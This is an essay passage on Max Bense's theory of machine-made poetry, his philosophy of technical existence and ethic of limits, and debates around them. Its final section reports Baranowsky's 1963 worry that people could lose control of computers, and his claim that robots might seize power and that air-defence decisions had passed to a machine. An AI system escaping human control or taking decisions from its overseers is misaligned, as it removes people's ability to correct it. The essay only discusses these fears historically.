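Bense set out a theory of machine-written texts in his *Theorie der Texte* (1962). In passages that Gendolla quotes in *No Preexistent World*, Bense writes that natural poetry presupposes a personal poetic consciousness with experiences, feelings, memories and thoughts, in short a "preexistent world", which it can put into language. Artificial poetry, for instance poetry made by a machine, has no such consciousness or world behind it. Natural poetry begins with an intention, whereas artificial poetry has only a material origin, by which Bense means a stock of words and a procedure for selecting from it.

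An artificial poem therefore has no "I" speaking in it and does not describe an invented world. If Lutz's lines suggest a gloomy village under a castle, Bense would call the suggestion involuntary. Some of the gloom comes from Kafka's vocabulary, and the reader adds the rest.

Bense wanted to know what one can still say about a text after giving up meaning and reference. His answer was to measure it, for example by counting how often each word occurs. Artificial poetry suited this purpose because it had no intended meaning to interfere with the analysis. Bajohr points out that Bense had no wish to rescue the author as genius. According to Bajohr, both Bense and Lutz would also have found it absurd to call the computer itself the author.

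A practical joke in December 1960 tested the distinction. Without explanation, the youth magazine *Ja und Nein* printed a Christmas poem under the name "electronus", which Lutz had generated in the same way from a new vocabulary. Bajohr quotes the letters from readers. One complained about such modern poets, another was pleased to see something modern at last, and a third did not understand the poem but felt there was something behind it. Only one recognised it as the work of a computer. Bajohr concludes that, unless they learn otherwise, readers assume a text has a human author who wants to tell them something.

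The joke resembles Turing's game, except that the readers did not know they were playing and could not ask questions. It is poor evidence that the machine was intelligent, because the machine had combined words at random. But it shows that natural and artificial poetry differ in how they are produced, and that a reader cannot always see this difference on the page.

Bense himself blurred the distinction between natural and artificial poetry. Coppola quotes the sentences that follow Bense's definitions, where Bense calls the distinction an ideal one and says that probably only approximations exist. A poet who handles metre very precisely already gives a natural poem some features of an artificial one. In the afterword to *Bestandteile des Vorüber*, a 1961 collection of his own texts, Bense explained that some contained machine-made passages, usually combined with pieces from the author's consciousness.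 Most, he added, were conscious imitations of what a machine could do. Coppola rejects the common belief that Bense programmed computers for his literary work and notes that Bense's surviving papers are largely handwritten.

One of these imitations lists all eight combinations of the phrases "red", "there" and "has ceased to be", each either affirmed or denied, in the order of a truth table. A computer could have printed it, but by Bense's definition it is still partly natural poetry, because a person chose the phrases and, if Coppola is right, meant them to show something passing away.

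Another text in the collection, about a train journey from Stuttgart to Hamburg in October 1959, borrows lines from Lutz's program. More lines of the same kind follow, and Coppola cannot tell whether they are unpublished output or Bense's imitations. Bense then writes "ich unterbreche" ("I interrupt"). Lutz's machine went on until somebody switched it off, whereas the writer stops because he has had enough or wants to say something else. This is an interpretation, but it agrees with the definition of natural poetry, in which the words begin with somebody's intention.

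Poets also get their material from texts, which is a harder problem for the definition. Gendolla recalls the scene in Goethe's *Werther* in which Lotte looks out at the rain after a thunderstorm and says only "Klopstock", the name of a poet, and Werther is overcome with feeling. The emotion comes from an ode they both know. Lutz's nouns come from Kafka in much the same way. Bense could reply that Lotte has read the ode and remembers it, while the Z22 merely stored some words from a novel. But that reply depends on her having had the experience, which the definition already assigns to humans.

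### What Bense states and what one can infer

Bense states that the car has a self only in its driver, who remains separate from it, and that the intelligence in the car is human intelligence that people put there. He also states that artificial poetry lacks a personal consciousness and a world of its own. These are limits of the machines he knew. He does not claim in any of these passages that a machine could never be conscious.

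His definition of artificial poetry could not establish that anyway. It sorts texts by whether a consciousness is behind them, and the machine is only an example of a source without one. If a machine ever had experiences and put them into words, its poems would count as natural poetry. The definition does not help determine whether a particular machine has experiences.

A further limit can only be inferred from Bense's account of doubt and proof. Lutz mentions a program, presented by American scientists at a conference in Paris, that could determine whether a theorem of Euclidean geometry was true. Such a program carries out proofs but does not evaluate Euclid's axioms, just as the Z22 does not evaluate whether sixteen nouns from Kafka are a sensible basis for a poem. In Bense's scheme, questioning these starting points belongs to doubt, and so to a person.

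The inference is sound for the programs of 1959 but weaker as a rule for all machines. Doubting can mean an operation, such as rejecting an assumption after it has led to bad results, and Lutz's proposed learning program would have done a little of that when it lowered the value of a pair of words. It can also mean the experience of being unsure while having to decide. Bense's scheme rules machines out only if doubt requires this experience as well as the operation, and he takes that requirement from his idea of existence, not from anything machines do.

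## What people need in a technical world

Bense was asking how people can live among machines before he published anything on computers. His essay "Technische Existenz" (Technical Existence) appeared in 1949 in a book of the same name. Its English translator, William Stewart, places it before Bense's exposure to cybernetics, on which Bense first published two years later (Stewart, in *The Higher Forms Are Also the Weaker Ones*). The gap before that exposure was short, since Bense also read Wiener's book in 1949. But in the passages that scholars quote from the essay, Bense writes about technology as a whole and does not mention computing machines.

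### A reality and no longer a project

In passages that Christoph Hubig quotes in the Universität Stuttgart volume, Bense describes technology as a net of visible and invisible functions, relations and structures. This net is the world people live in, "irrefutable reality and only reality", rather than a draft on paper that they could put off. Hubig reads this as a departure from the existentialists, for whom people first exist and then make themselves and their world by choosing. Bense agreed that a thinking person must know their own condition and work on it tirelessly, but for him this person starts in a world that technology has already changed irreversibly. For example, a young German in 1949 lived in a country shaped by the railways even if they chose not to work for them.

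Stewart calls this a "historical a priori", meaning that technology arose in history but now precedes and conditions whatever people think. Bense added that the technical world sometimes wears "masks" of nature or culture. A straightened river with grass on its banks would be an example.

According to Gunzenhäuser, Bense held that nobody can be at home in a technical world without intellect, which must be "theory, pure theory". In Bense's view, theory replaces ceremony and convention as the foundation of civilisation, and if it decayed, the technical world would decay with it. Taken literally, this is plausible, because a power grid fails once nobody understands it, whereas a village can keep up a custom after everyone has forgotten the reason for it. But this shows only that some people must have the theory, since most train passengers manage without knowing mechanics.

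Bense wanted theory as well as engineers, because he thought theory was the only means of keeping technology "mentally in hand". He looked for a theory that would trace exactly how constructions of thought become technical things. Without such a theory, he thought, calling for a habitable world was a "disconsolate wish". He also criticised people who were uneasy about technology for never having attempted an "archaeology of the technical world", which would uncover the stages of its development and show where each earlier view of the world had ended.

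Bense broadens the demand in a sentence printed on the cover of *Die technologische Bedingung*, edited by Hörl. He tells people to interpret, describe, explain, paint and judge the things they distrust, and to accept or reject them, because there is no other way to escape their oppression. This would let a painter or a novelist help make the world habitable, but it is hard to reconcile with "pure theory". Perhaps Bense used "theory" for any disciplined effort to understand, though he does not define it so widely in the quoted passages.

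### Perfecting the world but not the person

In another text of 1949, quoted by Walther (1993), Bense called technical civilisation the most powerful example of a "perfection", one that reshapes the life of every individual and every class. But he considered this perfection one-sided, writing that we may still be perfecting this world but are unable to perfect the human being "of this world for this world" (quoted by Gunzenhäuser). In his view, people had produced something they could not master intellectually, and without a theory of it they had no clear basis for ethical judgements within it.

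One could object that engineers should fit the world to people, rather than people to the world. Part of Bense's answer, in Hubig's account, is that the individual is the measure of whether a world is habitable. Individuals necessarily live under administration and regulation, which they should understand, but nobody may take away their chance to shape the world by their own lives. Bense called this a paradox and did not resolve it, but it rules out reading "perfect" as "train people until they fit".

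Bense's first remedy was a different education, in two parts. The functional part would give people a specialist's place in the world and enable them to fill it. The other would preserve their ability to produce aesthetic, ethical, religious and technical ideas and actions of their own. The inclusion of religious ones is surprising, since Bense was an atheist. He wanted only to supplement the classical, Christian-humanist idea of education with a "technical-social" one, a milder position than his polemics would suggest. This education should make people robust enough to live with increasingly complicated and sensitive products without "intellectual malaise".

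The two parts belong together because a specialist who only performs a function cannot ask whether it makes sense, and a thinker without technical knowledge cannot tell what is possible. The 1954 *Partisan Review* essay on Bense, otherwise critical, presents the same combination in the view that scholars, artists and scientists should cooperate only once each has absorbed the leading ideas of the time, which include practical skill as much as knowledge. The abstract of Stewart's 2021 University of Notre Dame lecture, *Encyclopedic Minds*, connects Bense's ideal of an "encyclopedic intellect" with his view that technology is both a condition for human existence and a threat to it.

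Bense had some opportunity to try this out. With the literary scholar Fritz Martini he founded Stuttgart's Studium Generale, a programme of general studies across the faculties, and ran it in the early 1950s. Günter Pritschow writes in the Universität Stuttgart volume that, after two wars, the programme was meant above all to make engineers aware of their responsibility to society. He regrets that efforts to shorten degree courses in the 1970s and 1980s ended such links between technology and the humanities. Bense had no interest in education as an academic subject, however. Felix von Cube, who made a career of applying Bense's methods to it, recalls that Bense responded to the word *Pädagogik* by asking how it was spelled.

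The second remedy was an ethic of limits. Bense imagined two tables side by side. The table of morality limits what people do, and the table of technology would limit which technical ideas they turn into reality. For example, morality can forbid a general to drop a bomb on a city, while the table of technology would address whether engineers should build the bomb at all. This example is not in the quoted passages, but Bense was writing four years after Hiroshima and wanted the new ethic to keep "technical self-destruction" in view. He thought ethics had fallen behind aesthetics in the European tradition and that even two great wars had not changed this.

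Hubig traces the idea of ethics as self-limitation to Kierkegaard. He explains that Bense thought it necessary because theoretical physics was advancing beyond what people could fully understand in practice, so they were applying things they grasped only in part. Kierkegaard himself made a leap into religion, which Bense refused to do. Günter Ropohl's notes from Bense's 1959 ethics lectures record the thesis that God must not exist if a person is to realise an ethical life. For Bense, limits on technology therefore have to come from people.

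Bense expected the fragility of technical things, and of the lives that depend on them, to force people into this restraint. Fragility is a good reason for restraint, but he was too hopeful, because governments had the same reason in the following decades and went on building bombs. The quoted passages also contain no rule for deciding which ideas to leave unrealised, so they give little help to an engineer who has to decide this year whether to build something, though the question they raise is a good one. Bense thought clear ethical judgement depended on a theory of technology that he said was missing, and Hubig agrees that there is still no such theory.

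### Programmable worlds

Twenty years later Bense put the matter more confidently. In his introduction to information-theoretical aesthetics (1969), he wrote that only anticipated worlds "are programmable", and that only programmable ones can be constructed and "humanly inhabited". This is a chain of necessary conditions:

humanly habitable → programmable → anticipated

So people cannot live humanely in a world that nobody has anticipated, but anticipating a world is not enough to make it humane. Planners could anticipate and program every detail of a prison, and Bense's sentence would not imply that the prison was humane.

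"Programmable" has a wider meaning here than in computing. Hubig takes a programmed world to be a freely designed one. On the preceding page of the book, Bense explains that the decisive thing about a mathematical description of the world is that it makes the world constructible. People can then plan an artificial reality with room for them as living and thinking beings. The geometry a surveyor uses to map a town, for instance, also allows an architect to draw one that does not exist yet.

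Bense's claim is too strong. Many people live well in old towns that grew house by house without an overall plan, and nobody designed the languages they speak. Bense could reply that somebody planned each house, or that he meant only worlds as technical as the modern one, where reactors and telephone networks have to be planned. The second reply is better, but it narrows his claim from all habitable worlds to large technical systems.

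The 1969 sentence also seems to conflict with Bense's insistence in 1949 that the world was no draft. The two statements are compatible if the earlier one concerns the existing technical world, which people cannot postpone, and the later one concerns the world they are going to build, which they can still design. The 1969 sentence even supports the ethic of limits, because people must anticipate what a technical idea would lead to before they can decide against it.

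Hubig calls the sentence Bense's utopia and warns against turning it into simple planning. He compares Bense with Albert Camus's Sisyphus, who keeps pushing the stone although it always rolls back. On this reading, a fully anticipated world is an ideal that nobody will reach, but it is valuable because it keeps people working on the real world. The comparison makes Bense's claim more modest than he wrote it, since his sentence does not suggest that the condition cannot be met.

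### Hubig's account of the opponents

Hubig describes three lines of attack on Bense, whom he defends. He calls the attackers an "unholy alliance" of conservative politics and the humanities that served it. His lecture contains material for a reply to each attack, though he does not answer them one by one.

Defenders of inherited values treated them as standards above history that could justify Western civilisation. Bense replies that views of the world are human products and go out of date, so people who mourn the old ones neglect the world they have. This is a good argument against leaving values to tradition, but it does not make values unnecessary. Bense's own ethic assumes that self-destruction is bad and that individuals count, and he would have to defend both assumptions against someone who rejected them.

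Opponents of Bense's method disliked its cold, archaeological view of texts and monuments. They believed that these carry human intentions and that later generations should learn from them. Hubig links these opponents with the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, who wrote of the "nameless authority" of tradition. Hubig replies that Bense examined the products of the past dispassionately to make room for new ones. In his aesthetics, Bense also went beyond measurement, using counting and calculation to isolate the material of a work and then analysing its signs to study what it means. This answers the charge that Bense ignored meaning, but it is a weaker reply to Gadamer, who could say that readers who treat a text as a dead product have already decided not to let it correct them.

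The third group saw Bense's rationalism as an attempt to dominate whatever is natural, spontaneous or emotional in people. Hubig answers with Thomas Mann's novel *Doctor Faustus*, in which a composer hopes to combine archaic drives with the strictest order but learns from the devil that civilisation has long since reshaped all such drives and even put them on the market. Bense believed that rational organisation opens up new means of expression, so he rejected the novelist Robert Musil's view that writers must preserve a region outside reason. Existential rationalism also involves doubting every proof that claims to cover everything.

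Yet Bense partly agreed with these critics. He wrote that in mathematics, as in music, the human element "has sunk to a minimum", which Hubig calls an existential loss that comes with objectivity. If so, the critics were right that something is lost, and the dispute is about whether anyone could recover it.

In the same volume, Horst Thomé raises a different doubt. Bense's rationalism was provocative in the 1950s because official culture hid technical and economic thinking behind talk of values. By 2000, innovation and efficiency had become the official slogans, and cultural heritage had to be justified by its usefulness to Germany as a business location. Thomé suggests that in this climate one could revive Bense as a "streamlined" scientist with private quirks, and that useless historical knowledge, which Bense thought obsolete, might now offer more resistance.

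Thomé is right about the vocabulary, but the resemblance covers only half of Bense's programme. The other half is a table of technology, which a policy of innovation and efficiency lacks. Ropohl, speaking at the same event, claimed Bense as an ally against such a policy and attacked the unrestrained flow of new products without regard for how far people can adapt.

### Baranowsky's question about robots

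In *Der Mensch und die kybernetische Maschine (I)*, Wolfgang Baranowsky quotes Bense while asking whether people could lose control of robots. The West German political monthly *Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik* has reprinted the article without a date, but Baranowsky calls cybernetics fourteen years young and counts from 1949, which gives 1963. The next article in the same issue refers back to the January and April issues of that year. The magazine also seems to reprint articles from sixty years earlier, since its file for July 2023 contains *Präsident Kennedys Friedens-Rede* (1963), President Kennedy's speech of 10 June that year. The file name of Baranowsky's article suggests September.

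Baranowsky compares the computer to a harbour pilot, who carries out the captain's commission but has wide discretion in how to do it. He argues that a machine that finds its own way to a result has some independence from its program, which raises the question of whether people might lose control of it. He then quotes Bense describing the computer as a more decisive event than the atomic bomb. The scanned text dates the quotation "1032", presumably for 1952, but Gunzenhäuser places it in the preface to Couffignal's book of 1955.

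The alarming material comes from outside the quotation. Baranowsky reports Wiener's worry that humanity could end up like the sorcerer's apprentice, who cannot remember the word that stops the broom, and his warning that nobody can have a slave who is both perfectly clever and perfectly obedient. Baranowsky adds that an electronic brain now runs American air defence. It checks radar reports, weighs the military risk and, in the worst case, puts the nuclear forces on alert and notifies the president. The president still formally decides, but Baranowsky thinks the real decision has passed to a machine without a conscience.

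Bense also worried about mastery, as his 1949 diagnosis shows. But his worry concerned technology in general, and he blamed the people who had built a world without a theory of it or an ethic for it. None of the passages quoted from him mentions a machine that escapes its makers, though these are only extracts and he may have mentioned one elsewhere.

Baranowsky's own conclusion is closer to Bense's than the quotation he chose. He thinks that a machine without self-awareness can have no values and will remain a slave, and that robots could seize power only if people lost their sense of good and evil. He therefore thinks safety depends partly on the machine lacking self-awareness, a premise Bense's diagnosis does not need. An air-defence computer is dangerous, whether or not it is self-aware, if the officers in charge do not understand how it reaches its results and nobody has asked whether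 anyone should build it.
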